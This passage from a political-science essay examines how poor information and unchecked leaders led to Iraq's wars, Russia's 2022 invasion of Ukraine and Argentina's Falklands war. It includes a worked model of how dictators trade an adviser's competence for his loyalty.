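The information problem is much easier to see after the war began. In late 1983 or early 1984 an officer told Saddam that armies equipped with the modern T-72 tank were putting the T-34, a Second World War design, back into service. Woods and colleagues call advice of this sort gross misinformation, and add that Saddam did not seem to know the difference. Yet he knew he had a problem. In July 1984 he complained to air force officers that investigators produced whatever findings they thought he wanted, and insisted that the truth satisfied him, "even the painful one". He had also begun visiting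 the front to question ordinary soldiers alongside their commanders. These efforts don't seem to have helped much, since an officer who brought bad news still risked his career, and perhaps his life, if Saddam did not mean what he said.

### Kuwait, 1990

Two years after the ceasefire, Iraq was short of money. Saudi Arabia had turned much of its wartime lending into gifts, but Kuwait wanted repayment and was producing more oil than its agreed quota, which held prices down. Saddam claimed that every $1 drop in the price of a barrel cost Iraq $1 billion a year. Woods reports that in mid-July 1990 Iraq demanded that Kuwait pay $2.4 billion for a disputed oil field and $12 billion for its part in lowering prices, cancel a $10 billion debt, and grant Iraq a long lease on Bubiyan Island.

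By then Saddam also believed that Kuwait was part of an American and Israeli plot against Iraq. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* traces this belief to the end of the Cold War. Saddam expected the United States to dominate the world for about five years, until Japan and Europe caught up. He thought it would use that time to work with Israel to control the Gulf and weaken Iraq. By the summer he had decided that Kuwait was overproducing oil on behalf of the United States and Israel.

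Very few people knew that Saddam was planning to invade Kuwait. He had Aayad al-Rawi, chief of staff of the Republican Guard, the regime's elite force, draw up the plan with a small, secretive team. Ra'ad Hamdani, whose armoured brigade was to lead the attack, learned of it on 20 July after swearing an oath of secrecy. Hamdani had expected at most an operation to recover a strip of border with oil under it. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, said in 1996 that the invasion surprised him. Al-Khazraji had an obvious interest in distancing himself from it, but his account fits Woods's finding that few people were involved in the planning.

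Shortly before 15 July, senior politicians discussed Kuwait with Saddam while reviewing a letter of complaint to the Arab League. One of them, Muhammad, wanted to skip the letter and seize the oil wells by surprise, before other Arab states could put troops in the way. Taha Ma'ruf objected that the world would see Iraq as the aggressor and wanted to involve the League first. They argued about timing and justification, but nobody in the published passages asked what the United States would do if Iraq used force.

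Iraqi military intelligence may have raised that question. In a 2001 summary, the directorate claimed to have reported on 25 July 1990 that Kuwait would try to internationalize a crisis and that Washington had declared it would help Kuwait. The summary is weaker evidence than the original report would be, because the directorate had reason to make its record look better after Iraq lost the war.

Saddam seems to have expected American hostility but doubted that it would matter much. In a speech in February 1990, he recalled how quickly the United States left Lebanon after losing some Marines. On 2 August, six Republican Guard divisions overran Kuwait within hours. Five days later, he told colleagues that the Americans could only bomb, and challenged them to name a case where "an airplane has settled any situation".

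At another meeting, which Woods and colleagues also date to 7 August, Saddam asked the Revolutionary Command Council what to do with Kuwait and told one member to answer in one word. Several members favoured self-rule or delay. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, suggested a looser union for about a year. Saddam said he wanted full union "tomorrow", and the council announced it the next day. The minister of agriculture called the conquest "a miracle and more than a miracle" when Saddam put the merger to his ministers that week.

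In October Saddam thought the chance of war was about even. He also said he had forbidden the intelligence services to analyse the United States and told them to send him news instead, because analysis "is my specialty". By the end of the year the coalition had 676,000 ground troops facing 336,000 Iraqis. The United Nations Security Council set 15 January 1991 as the deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait. Saddam let it pass, and bombing began two days later. The bombing wrecked much of Iraq's infrastructure, its air force and its navy. The ground campaign took 100 hours. Iraqi troops had looted Kuwait and set fire to its oil wells. Iraq remained under UN sanctions for years afterwards.

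### Fear, debt and Washington

Personalist rule is only one explanation for these wars. *Revolution and War* (Nelson 2018) identifies two motives that scholars commonly give for the invasion of Iran: the chance of gain while Iran was weak, and fear that Iran would spread its revolution to Iraq. The political scientist Gregory Gause favours fear as the explanation for both wars, mainly because of their timing. According to the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his case, *The Devil Made Him Do It*, Iran had been in trouble since 1977, yet Saddam backed the shah and held off even after the revolution had gutted the Iranian officer corps. He attacked only after Iran had tried to stir up a revolt and Iraqi Shi'ites had shown serious discontent. Iraq could also have taken Kuwait at almost any time, and Saddam might have had nuclear weapons first if he had waited another year or two. *Saddam, Israel,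 and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki 2011) argues that he wanted these weapons for offensive purposes.

The September 1980 recording supports opportunity as a motive more than Gause's argument would suggest. One speaker called the moment a historic chance and said international conditions had never been better. The discussion was mostly about land, though this may be because Saddam was preparing a public speech about lost territory.

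Any Iraqi government, including a party committee, would have feared Iran. That fear explains why Iraq wanted a weaker neighbour, but it does not fully explain the invasion. Iraq was already arming Arab rebels inside Iran, hunting Iranian agents and fighting along the border, and a frightened but cautious leadership could have continued doing those things without launching a full invasion. Saddam's freedom to overrule doubters is a plausible further explanation for why Iraq invaded.

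Debt and low oil prices explain well why Saddam targeted Kuwait. But much of the debt came from the war with Iran, so this economic explanation depends partly on his earlier decision to invade Iran. Debt also cannot explain why he annexed all of Kuwait, or why he kept his troops there while a coalition assembled on the border.

Some critics blame Washington for the invasion of Kuwait, arguing that it gave Saddam a green light on 25 July 1990, when the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told him that the United States took "no position" on his dispute with Kuwait. Glaspie said afterwards that she had given clear and repeated warnings, and that "we foolishly did not realize he was stupid". The Iraqi records are evidence against the critics' view. Saddam had already told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in April 1990 that Iraq was ready to fight America, although Woods suspects that he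 was partly performing for the camera. Brands and Palkki, quoted in *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War*, describe his view of the United States as "consistently and virulently hostile". A leader who believes that Washington is directing a plot against him has little reason to take its neutrality as permission.

Critics make a similar charge about President Carter and the invasion of Iran, but it has the same problem, because Saddam told advisers in November 1979 that the United States had arranged the shah's overthrow. A blunter threat in July 1990 might still have deterred him, but it might also have confirmed what he already thought.

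The most serious rival explanation is that Saddam reasoned soundly from bad premises. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* rejects megalomania and irrationality as explanations and argues that he understood the United States poorly. Some of his suspicions were correct. The United States and Israel were in fact supplying Iran with weapons, as MERIP (2015) points out in a review of a history of the Iran-Iraq war. Aziz also reasoned well at times. In October 1990 he argued that no American president would risk a war over Christmas, and the bombing did not begin until mid-January.

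This account describes persuasively how Saddam thought. But it is less of an alternative to the personalist explanation than it seems, because his position helped keep his mistaken premises in place. He decided who could study the United States and what they could tell him. His most important mistaken premise was that American air power could not decide a war, and he had told the intelligence officers best placed to correct it not to try.

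But his associates shared many of his beliefs. His half-brother Barzan al-Tikriti wrote to him in 1989 as though cooperation between Washington and Tehran were a fact, and Hamdani, like many other Republican Guard officers, accepted the regime's argument that fellow Arab states owed Iraq gratitude and respect. Even if these men had been able to overrule Saddam, that alone would not have made them better informed.

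### Surviving defeat

Saddam described the war with Iran as a great victory, and nobody in Iraq could hold him to account for it. If the leadership had been able to dismiss him for the war's failure, someone else might have been in charge by 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

Defeat in Kuwait came much closer to ending Saddam's rule, though the threat came from a popular revolt and not from his colleagues. As the army fell apart in the spring of 1991, Shi'ites rebelled in the south and Kurds in the north. According to a recording from that spring, one official walked through every district of his area looking for someone friendly and found nobody. A provincial governor admitted that "we used to lie to the command", since anyone who talked differently from the others risked losing his post. Saddam recalled a party official telling him that people were upset about his offer to withdraw from Kuwait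 because it took away their chance to kill Americans. He was pleased to hear it, but wondered whether the man was only trying to make him feel better.

The Republican Guard was central to putting down the revolts, with help from the air force and the Mujahedin-e-Khalq, a force of Iranian exiles based in Iraq. Saddam then turned to tribal leaders. Some told him they had handed over the names of more than 60,000 deserters under an amnesty, and assured him they would kill anyone who lied to him.

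The coalition's choices also helped Saddam. It declared a ceasefire on its own initiative, and its commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, said it had never intended to overrun Iraq. Saddam's survival shows that his colleagues could not or would not remove him, as Weeks's theory requires, but it owed something to luck and to his enemies' restraint.

Saddam had not felt safe before the invasion either. Two days after invading Kuwait, he told the president of Yemen that he could not accept Iraq's economic hardship "because it means our failure". A few years later he compared Iraq's position to that of an army that must cross a minefield quickly because artillery will destroy it if it stops, and spoke of "the death of our regime". This sounds much like the gamble for resurrection that Goemans and Chiozza describe. A ruler whom no committee can dismiss may still fear a coup or a revolt, and that fear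 can push him towards war. This qualifies the idea that personalist rulers fight because they have nothing to lose.

The lack of punishment also affected what the regime learned. Saddam later said the Gulf War had been "beneficial for us". When his officers studied it, he often pressed them towards conclusions he had already chosen, and in 1995 he was still correcting his staff's analysis of American air power.

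### If his colleagues could have overruled him

Any account of what a different leadership would have done is partly guesswork, but the records show that in 1980 at least two senior men foresaw a long war. If they had held real power, they might have insisted on keeping the captured border posts and bargaining over the river. Iraq had compromised before, in 1975, when Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr was still president. But this is weak evidence that limits on a leader's power made a difference, because Saddam was already very powerful then and Iran was much stronger.

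In 1986 Saddam's generals persuaded him to give them more control over military operations, and a party congress confirmed the change. Iraq did better in the war over the next two years, and in April 1988 its army recaptured the Fao peninsula. Chemical weapons and Iranian exhaustion may explain much of this improvement. Still, the episode suggests that professional officers disagreed with how Saddam ran the war and that he could give way when it was going badly enough.

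The evidence that a collective leadership would have kept the peace is weaker for July 1990. Ma'ruf wanted to work through the Arab League first, but Muhammad was in more of a hurry than Saddam. A collective leadership might well have threatened Kuwait, or even seized the border oil wells and then negotiated. It seems less likely that it would have taken the whole country, because several members of the council hesitated over annexation even when Iraq already held Kuwait and Saddam was waiting for their answer.

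The strongest case is the winter of 1990–91. The danger was easy to see by then, because coalition troops were in Saudi Arabia and the 15 January deadline was public. Withdrawal was also a real option. Saddam had considered pulling out that autumn and leaving a puppet government behind, and he offered to withdraw in February, after a month of bombing. Colleagues who could remove him would have had reason and time to make him withdraw before the deadline. They probably would have done so, but this is not certain, since they owed their positions to him and many believed in the same conspiracy.

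## Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Outsiders know about Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine from officials who talked to journalists, from Western and Ukrainian intelligence, and from documents that Ukraine captured or obtained. Nothing like Saddam Hussein's tapes has come out of the Kremlin. The sources have their own interests. Ukrainian officers are describing an enemy, and anonymous Russian insiders gain from saying that nobody consulted them. But the sources agree that very few people took part in the decision and that the plan assumed Ukraine would hardly resist.

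Putin had led Russia for more than twenty years when he launched the full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In 2014 he had taken Crimea from Ukraine almost without a fight and backed separatists in the eastern region of Donbas.

### Who knew

In July 2021, the FSB, Russia's main security service, apparently received orders to plan an occupation of Ukraine, according to *Preliminary Lessons from Russia’s Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2023). Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, and drew mainly on interviews with Ukrainian agencies and on captured material. The FSB's section for Ukraine grew from about two dozen people to more than 200. That autumn, Russian agents in Ukraine began taking short holidays in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt, where they met their handlers.

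Hundreds of people therefore worked on some part of the preparations, but hardly any had a say in whether to invade. In early November the director of the CIA, William Burns, went to Moscow and told Nikolai Patrushev, one of Putin's most hawkish advisers, that Washington knew about the plans. A Foreign Affairs essay reposted by geopolitic.ro (2023) points out that Putin still hid his intentions from his own troops after this. Secrecy could no longer help him surprise the Americans, but it could still leave Russian units unprepared.

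On the day of the invasion, a group of Russian businessmen waiting in the Kremlin asked the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, how Putin could have planned such a war with so few people. Lavrov supposedly answered that Putin had three advisers, Ivan the Terrible, Peter the Great and Catherine the Great. The Financial Times got the story from one of the businessmen, and New Eastern Europe (2023) warns that it is hard to verify. According to the Financial Times account, quoted by the blog pvewood (2023), most senior Kremlin officials and economic ministers had not believed an invasion was possible. It is easier to believe that the wider elite was surprised, because so many of its members had left their money and yachts within reach of Western sanctions.

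Three days earlier, on 21 February, Russian television had shown Putin asking his Security Council, one member at a time, whether Russia should recognise the two separatist republics in Donbas as independent states. Sergei Naryshkin, head of the foreign intelligence service, suggested giving the West a last chance to press Kyiv into a settlement. Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing the republics, and Putin reminded him that this was not the question. Everybody then supported recognition.

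The broadcast is poor evidence of how Putin reached his decision, since he staged the meeting for an audience. The members voted only on recognition, and nobody asked them about marching on Kyiv. But all of them had publicly shared responsibility for the step that led to war, and viewers had seen Putin rebuke a member who hesitated. Saddam had pressed his own council in much the same way over Kuwait.

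According to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, which summarises RUSI's research, Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, also told Putin that his people needed more time and asked him to delay the invasion. Putin refused. If this is right, at least one unwelcome message reached him, though it was about when to invade, not whether to.

### What the FSB reported

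Putin relied mostly on reports from his former colleagues in the security services, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. Some of these reports came from the FSB's Fifth Service, the unit under General Sergey Beseda that gathers intelligence on the former Soviet republics.

The Fifth Service commissioned surveys across Ukraine in February 2022, and two RUSI analysts saw the results. RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* describes a gloomy and distrustful public. Only 27 percent trusted the office of the president, 11 percent trusted parliament and 8 percent trusted political parties. Forty percent said they would not defend the country against an invasion, and about half of those expected to "adapt and survive". But 68 percent supported the army, and 51 percent thought it could repel an attack.

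If 40 percent would not fight, up to 60 percent might, so these figures were weak evidence that Ukrainians would surrender, though an official who wanted good news could find it in them. The Washington Post, whose reporting Orange News summarises, concluded that polls done for the FSB showed that a large share of Ukrainians were willing to resist. Ukrainian and Western officials told the newspaper that the FSB nevertheless kept assuring the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome a new government. Nobody has established whether Putin saw the polls. The February surveys came seven months after the order to plan an occupation, so they cannot have prompted that order, although the FSB had data on Ukrainian opinion going back to 2006.

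Deliberate deception only partly explains the FSB's misleading intelligence. *5 things you need to know about Russia's intelligence failures*, on Johnson's Russia List, lists the Post's finding that FSB officers were arranging where they would live in Kyiv in the last days before the war. Officers who knew their reports were false would have had less reason to do this. RUSI's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) quotes Watling and colleagues, who found a habit of "overreporting one's successes and concealing weaknesses to superiors". If every level exaggerates a little, the officers at the top can sincerely believe a false picture that no single subordinate invented. The FSB had also spent years and large sums recruiting Ukrainian politicians and officials, and admitting that this network was weak would have shown that the money had bought little.

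### The plan and the war

Putin approved a plan to take over Ukraine in ten days and annex it by August 2022, according to the Kyiv Post's account of *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022). A fast attack on Kyiv would kill, capture or drive out President Volodymyr Zelensky, and the FSB would then install a government of its own. The FSB championed this approach, according to the Washington Post's *Russia’s Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*.

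| What the plan assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's government falls within days | Zelensky stayed in Kyiv and remained in office |
| Russian troops take the capital | They withdrew from around Kyiv after about five weeks |
| Ukraine's army offers little organised resistance | It was still holding Russia to a stalemate four years later |
| Russia annexes the country by August 2022 | In September 2022 Russia declared four regions annexed, none of which it fully held |

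Watling and colleagues think the planners were trying to repeat the 2014 seizure of Crimea. The army lacked fuel and ammunition and moved in long, poorly protected columns, which suggests that it was sent to make a show of force, without serious preparation for a long campaign. The seizure of Crimea had succeeded partly because Ukraine's general staff refused to order its air defences to fire on the Russian aircraft carrying troops there. In 2022, the Ukrainians fought back when the Russians tried to land airborne troops on airfields near Kyiv.

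RUSI's researchers found, according to The Insider, that the secrecy Russia used to deceive Ukraine had also left its own forces unprepared to carry out the plan at the tactical level. The Economist, reviewing the same research, concluded that the invasion was still not bound to fail. North of Kyiv, Russian soldiers outnumbered Ukrainian soldiers twelve to one.

Sonin's *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024) cites conservative estimates that the war had killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers and civilians and displaced millions of people by mid-2024. About a million Russians had left their country by then. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million military casualties, including up to 325,000 dead, and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead. The World Bank and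 its partners put the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion as of the end of 2024. In February 2026 Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Four years of hell* (2026) still described the two armies as stalemated.

### A theory of degenerate autocracy

Putin had councils, intelligence services and thousands of career officials to advise him. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that a calculating ruler with such resources could still end up badly advised because repression and bad advice reinforce each other.

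They had worked on parts of this problem for years. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), named after sultans' chief ministers, was the first formal model of the loyalty-competence trade-off in dictatorships, according to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach. An able minister is useful to a ruler, but he is also better at judging when the ruler is about to fall and when changing sides would benefit him. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author called it a "toy model", meaning that it shows roughly how things work but can't produce precise forecasts. A 2015 paper studied whether the winners of power struggles kill or spare the losers. The 2023 model combines the two questions, and in 2026 the pair studied advice again, this time with AI as the adviser.

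In the model, a ruler who faces a challenger is vulnerable with probability q, but does not know whether he is. He can take a strong measure, which lowers his payoff by C, or a weak one, which does not lower it. He falls only if he is vulnerable and takes the weak measure.

The ruler appoints an adviser to assess the danger. Every adviser notices a real threat, but a less competent one is more likely to see a threat that doesn't exist. If the ruler is safe, an adviser of competence θ sees a false threat with probability 1 − θ.

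An adviser who sees a threat can report it or tell the ruler that all is well. An honest adviser receives a wage, w. A dishonest one receives a reward, R, from the challenger if the threat was real, but if it was a false alarm the ruler survives and inflicts a punishment, π. The adviser betrays the ruler when

R > w + (1 − θ) × ((1 − q)/q) × (w + π)

The right-hand side shrinks as θ rises, so abler advisers can be bought with smaller bribes. They can be nearly certain that the threat is real and that the ruler will not be around to punish them. Less able advisers stay loyal because they suspect that the alarm may be false.

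To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, let q = 0.2, w = 1 and π = 4, and suppose the challenger's offers are drawn at random from an exponential distribution with an average of 5. The last two columns give the probabilities in a period when a challenger appears.

| Adviser | Chance that an alarm is real | Offer needed to buy him | Ruler falls | Ruler takes a strong measure he did not need |
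|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able (θ = 0.9) | 71% | 3 | 11% | 4% |
| Mediocre (θ = 0.5) | 33% | 11 | 2% | 36% |

The ruler's choice of adviser depends on how much he would lose by falling from power. Suppose a strong measure leaves him worse off by 10. If falling means a quiet retirement that he values at 30 less than ruling, he loses 4.6 on average with the able adviser and 6.0 with the mediocre one, so he appoints the able one. If it means prison or death, a loss of 100, he loses 12.2 on average with the able adviser and 7.6 with the mediocre one, so he appoints the mediocre one. He would do the same for any loss from falling above about 46.

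Repression raises that loss. Whoever wins a power struggle decides whether to repress the loser. Doing so makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but others remember it. A ruler who has repressed once cannot recover his reputation, so he has no reason to stop. Anyone who overthrows him has to expect the same treatment if the old ruler ever returns to power, and will therefore repress him first rather than let him retire quietly, unless he seems likely to die soon anyway.

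Rivals who have not repressed opponents before can sometimes spare each other. In nineteenth-century Mexico, for example, 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once, and General Santa Anna came back at least five times. This restraint is easier to sustain when repression is very painful for the loser and not very effective for the winner. But a world in which everyone represses is always stable, because a leader who expects no mercy gains nothing by showing it. The model also implies that, unless nobody represses, more effective repression leads rulers to choose less able advisers.

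### How well the model fits Russia

Egorov and Sonin write that poorer advisers make a fatal mistake more likely, but their equations support a narrower claim. In the table, the ruler with the mediocre adviser loses power less often than the one with the able adviser. He makes more wrong decisions overall, about 38 percent compared with about 15 percent, but the increase comes entirely from wasteful action against threats that did not exist.

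The invasion could be a mistake of this kind, if Putin attacked because his advisers had exaggerated the danger from Ukraine. But the model cannot account for the best-documented error, the belief that Kyiv would fall within days, because it contains no foreign enemy whose strength an adviser could underestimate, and a strong measure always works in it.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, advisers deceive the ruler because a rival has offered them something, and heavier punishment makes them more honest. The FSB officers who inflated their successes seem to have been protecting their careers and budgets, and no evidence has emerged that they were working for someone who hoped to replace Putin. In Iraq, fear of punishment made officials lie more. Both cases fit the ordinary information problem better than they fit the model.

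Other assumptions matter less. The model has one adviser who serves for one period, but Egorov and Sonin say a council would give the same main results. It also assumes that the ruler can see how competent an adviser is but not how loyal, and that the ruler cares most about survival.

The early steps of the argument have some support. Russia became more repressive before the war. Its best-known opposition leader, Alexei Navalny, survived a poisoning in 2020 and went to prison in 2021. *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine* (Watling and Reynolds, 2022) described a state that was expanding its means of repression and closing civic organisations. It is hard to tell whether this made Putin more afraid of losing office. In 2020 he changed the constitution so that he could stay in office until 2036 and signed a law giving former presidents lifetime immunity. Both acts are consistent with such a fear, but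 also with a simple wish to keep ruling.

The evidence that Putin preferred loyalty to ability is mixed. Despite rumours of Beseda's arrest, he and other FSB leaders reportedly kept their posts after the intelligence failure. An RFE/RL interviewer noted that American officials later said they had seen no sign that Putin had held anyone to account. A ruler who wanted accurate intelligence would have had good reason to replace the FSB leaders, though firing them in wartime would have meant admitting a mistake. Putin had also kept a respected economist, Elvira Nabiullina, at the head of the central bank since 2013. He seems to have tolerated ability in economic policy, where it posed little threat to him, but left economic officials out of the decision to go to war.

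Sonin's 2024 essay gives another reason for bad advice, one that does not depend on the cycle of repression and rising stakes. Drawing on the political scientist Vladimir Gel'man, he argues that Russian institutions exist largely to enrich the people who run them. The security services used their large staffs and budgets to protect a small elite and take over other people's property. Officers used to this work could misjudge Ukraine even if the ruler felt safe.

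The theory's historical evidence is also one-sided. Egorov and Sonin list famous disasters, including Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Mao's Great Leap Forward and Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, without asking how often rulers with equally loyal advisers avoided disaster. Some of their examples, such as Japan in 1941, don't involve a personalist ruler by Weeks's definition. Egorov and Sonin also predicted in April 2023 that the war would very probably destroy Putin's regime. Nearly three years later he was still in power, which fits Weeks's finding that unconstrained rulers often survive their military failures better than it fits their prediction.

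### NATO and Ukraine's growing army

Putin blamed Western encroachment. In December 2021 Russia demanded treaties that would stop NATO, the American-led alliance, from expanding further, but the United States and its allies would not sign them. Meanwhile, Ukraine was growing stronger. Its military budget rose from 3 percent of Russia's in 2013 to 11 percent in 2020, according to *What Led to Putin's Blunder in Ukraine?* on Johnson's Russia List. Someone directly involved in the Western intelligence effort told the BBC's *Ukraine* that Putin felt he had "a closing window of opportunity". A collective leadership in Moscow might have felt the same pressure.

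This explains the timing better than a theory of personalist rule can, since Putin had been powerful for years before he invaded. But 11 percent is a small fraction, and Ukraine had no early prospect of joining NATO. Putin and his aides claimed to have evidence that Ukraine was about to attack the separatists in Donbas, but never produced it. Brewminate's *Russian Imperialism* argues that tension over NATO had risen and fallen for decades and was not the main reason for the invasion. Russia did not attack Finland when it joined the alliance in 2023, though by then the Russian army was occupied in Ukraine.

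The security argument is also hard to reconcile with the invasion plan, which assumed that Ukraine's army would put up almost no organised resistance. A leadership that believed this army was becoming dangerous enough to justify a war should have prepared for a harder fight.

### Empire

Another explanation is that much of the Russian elite never accepted Ukraine as a separate country. Putin said that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and that the Soviet authorities created Ukraine artificially. Sonin compares these claims with a remark by the Soviet minister Vyacheslav Molotov, who called Poland the ugly child of the Versailles treaty after helping to invade it in 1939. According to Sonin, Russia has almost no tradition of opposing expansion in principle, and even liberal politicians have tried to use imperial rhetoric.

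Sonin doesn't think imperial ideology alone explains the war. Most former empires went through decades of nostalgia without trying to reconquer what they had lost. This comparison is slightly too favorable to them, because France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria before giving them up, and did so as a democracy. Sonin concludes that the invasion required both the imperial ideology, which created the desire for it, and a personalist system, which allowed a reckless decision to go ahead.

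His essay notes that Russians who opposed the wars in Afghanistan and Chechnya mostly objected to the cost and did not question whether Russia should hold such territory. This suggests that colleagues might have mattered even if they shared Putin's aims, since a committee of imperialists could have wanted Ukraine as much as Putin did and still asked how many soldiers it would take. The sociologist Konstantin Gaaze, by contrast, distrusts explanations based on either Russia's imperial mindset or Putin's character. In an interview in Russia.Post's *‘Walking a Fine Line’* (2026), he traces the war to particular decisions, coalitions and disappointed expectations. If coalitions inside the regime helped produce the invasion, Putin was less alone than the story about his three advisers suggests.

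### The West made some of the same mistakes

Many people who had nothing to fear from Putin also expected Ukraine to lose quickly. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The RUSI analysts who examined the FSB's surveys wrote that Russia could defeat Ukraine's forces and called the Ukrainian public's faith in its army worrying. They worked in a free country and still got this wrong, so Putin's overconfidence about his army is weak evidence that personalist rule had distorted the information he received. Russia's weaknesses in planning, logistics and readiness, which CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* blames for much of the failure, were hard to see before the fighting started.

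The same analysts were much better at judging what would follow a Russian victory. They called occupying a hostile country a major gamble and warned that air attacks and casualties could make Ukrainians more determined. The FSB had planned occupation administrations for Kyiv and the regions east of the Dnieper river, but not for the rest of western Ukraine, where resistance was likely to be strongest. Underestimating the difficulty of occupation is easier to blame on the regime, since outsiders with access to the same polls saw the danger.

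Sonin notes that the experts who judged the costs of a large war correctly were often the ones who predicted that Russia would not invade, because they assumed that Putin could see the costs too. Yet by April 2022 he plainly could see many of them, and he kept fighting for years. Ending a failed war is a different decision from starting one, because withdrawal would have exposed the failure and perhaps endangered him at home. Still, his persistence suggests that better intelligence in February might have changed the plan of attack without preventing the war, whereas colleagues able to remove him could have prevented the invasion or ended the war later.

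## Argentina in 1982: a disastrous war begun by a junta

Leopoldo Galtieri, Argentina's president in 1982, governed with the commanders of the navy and the air force, and his fellow officers could remove him. The three men decided together to seize the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims as the Malvinas. Argentina lost the war, and Galtieri was out of office within eleven weeks of the invasion. The case shows that colleagues who can dismiss a leader do not always prevent a disastrous war.

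### How the commanders decided

Britain had taken the islands in 1833, and talks about sovereignty had stalled because the islanders wanted to stay British. Argentina's armed forces had ruled the country since a coup in 1976. Galtieri, who commanded the army, became president in December 1981. The other members of the junta were Admiral Jorge Anaya and the air force commander, Basilio Lami Dozo.

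After the war a new junta appointed six retired officers, two from each service, to find out what had gone wrong. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Argentine Junta* describes their files as the main surviving record of Argentine decisions before and during the war. The six had some reason to blame a few commanders rather than the armed forces as a whole, but they could demand secret papers and question the people involved. Their findings appear in the Instituto de Relaciones Internacionales' *Informe Rattenbach* (2007), named after the general who led the inquiry.

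The navy started planning first. A few days after Galtieri took office, Anaya quietly told Vice-Admiral Juan José Lombardo to plan an occupation of the islands. *The Year of the Malvinas* reports that Lombardo remembered being told to "take them but not necessarily to keep them". The army and air force learned of the idea on 5 January 1982, and a week later the junta ordered plans for an invasion in case talks with Britain failed. Galtieri may not have been waiting for the talks to fail. On 16 February, before the next round opened in New York, he told an official named Roca that he was going to take the islands.

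Three senior officers did the planning without staff, and secrecy rules kept them from consulting specialists. They concluded that the forces would be ready from 15 May. On 19 March, Argentine scrap-metal workers landed on South Georgia, another British island, without reporting to British officials there. Britain sent a ship with 22 marines to remove them. The junta feared that Britain would also reinforce the Falklands, so it brought the invasion forward by about six weeks.

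The commanders took these decisions in a body called the Military Committee. The Argentine Military Committee's *Actas No.2 “M”/82* (1982) show that on 23 March it named the operation "Blue" and told the foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, to prolong his conversations with the British ambassador. The committee's *Proceedings No.4 “M”/82* (1982) show that three days later it ordered the landing and barred civilian officials from working on the subsequent government measures until the operation was over. Argentine troops landed on 2 April and quickly overcame a garrison of about 70 marines.

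### What they expected Britain to do

The inquiry found that the junta had relied on two unwritten assumptions. The first was that Britain would respond with diplomacy and that any ships it sent would be for show. The second was that the United States would stop the conflict from escalating and make both sides negotiate. Senior officers and civilians told the inquiry that they had thought a full-scale British military response almost impossible.

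A source told American intelligence much the same within days of the landing. According to the CIA's *Telegram From the Central Intelligence Agency to Multiple Recipients* (1982), Galtieri and Lami Dozo had been certain that Britain would not intervene. They expected it to behave like a gentleman in a duel, who retires once his opponent has drawn blood. The CIA suspected that the report was part of an Argentine campaign to get Washington to restrain London, so the source may have had a motive for describing the junta as surprised. But Argentina's military preparations support the account, since it had no plan for defending the islands against a serious attack until 12 April, ten days after taking them.

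This was a failure of information in a regime whose leader did not dominate his colleagues. Secrecy caused much of the harm that fear caused in Saddam's Iraq. The planners had mentioned the danger of a British response in their written conclusions, but according to the *Informe Rattenbach* they did not stress it when they met the commanders on 26 March. A planning directive was supposed to include an assessment of how the world would react, but instead it had a note saying that the foreign minister would prepare one when the committee thought it necessary.

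### Staying to fight

The junta's bad assumptions explain why it landed troops better than they explain why it went on to fight a war. Ronald Reagan telephoned Galtieri on 1 April to warn him that Britain would fight, and Margaret Thatcher's government sent a task force two days later. British forces did not begin retaking territory until 25 April. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen (2001) point out in *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* that the junta had more than three weeks to correct its mistake.

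The junta had originally planned to occupy the islands and then negotiate. The historian Felipe Pigna, quoted in the Buenos Aires Times, says Galtieri decided to stay when he saw the crowds celebrating beneath his balcony. The inquiry also thought that his public promises had taken away his room to bargain. But the Argentine Military Committee's *Actas No.8 “M”/82* (1982) show that on 3 April, the day after the landing, the commanders were already working out what reinforcements to send. Popular enthusiasm probably made it harder to reverse a decision that the officers had already begun to make.

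Galtieri's fellow officers restricted him further. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who tried to mediate, came to believe that every decision needed the consent of every army corps commander and their equivalents in the navy and air force. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen call the officers the junta's true constituency. A president who needs that many people's agreement would find it hard to start or end a war against their wishes.

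The services also fought separately. The army kept its mountain troops at home in case Chile attacked, though Argentine intelligence thought this very unlikely. It sent conscripts from the tropical north to a cold, wet battlefield instead. The air force flew from the mainland, a round trip of 800 miles. The navy had pressed hardest for war, but kept its fleet in port after a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* on 2 May. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen argue that each service was protecting its most valued units at the expense of the others. But the navy had a simpler reason, since it had no good defence against British nuclear submarines.

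Argentina surrendered on 14 June, after about 650 Argentines and 255 British servicemen had died. Galtieri's fellow generals forced him out within days. Saddam escaped that punishment after Kuwait, but the prospect of it had not prevented Argentina's war. In December 1983 the armed forces handed power to an elected government.

### Did it matter that they were officers?

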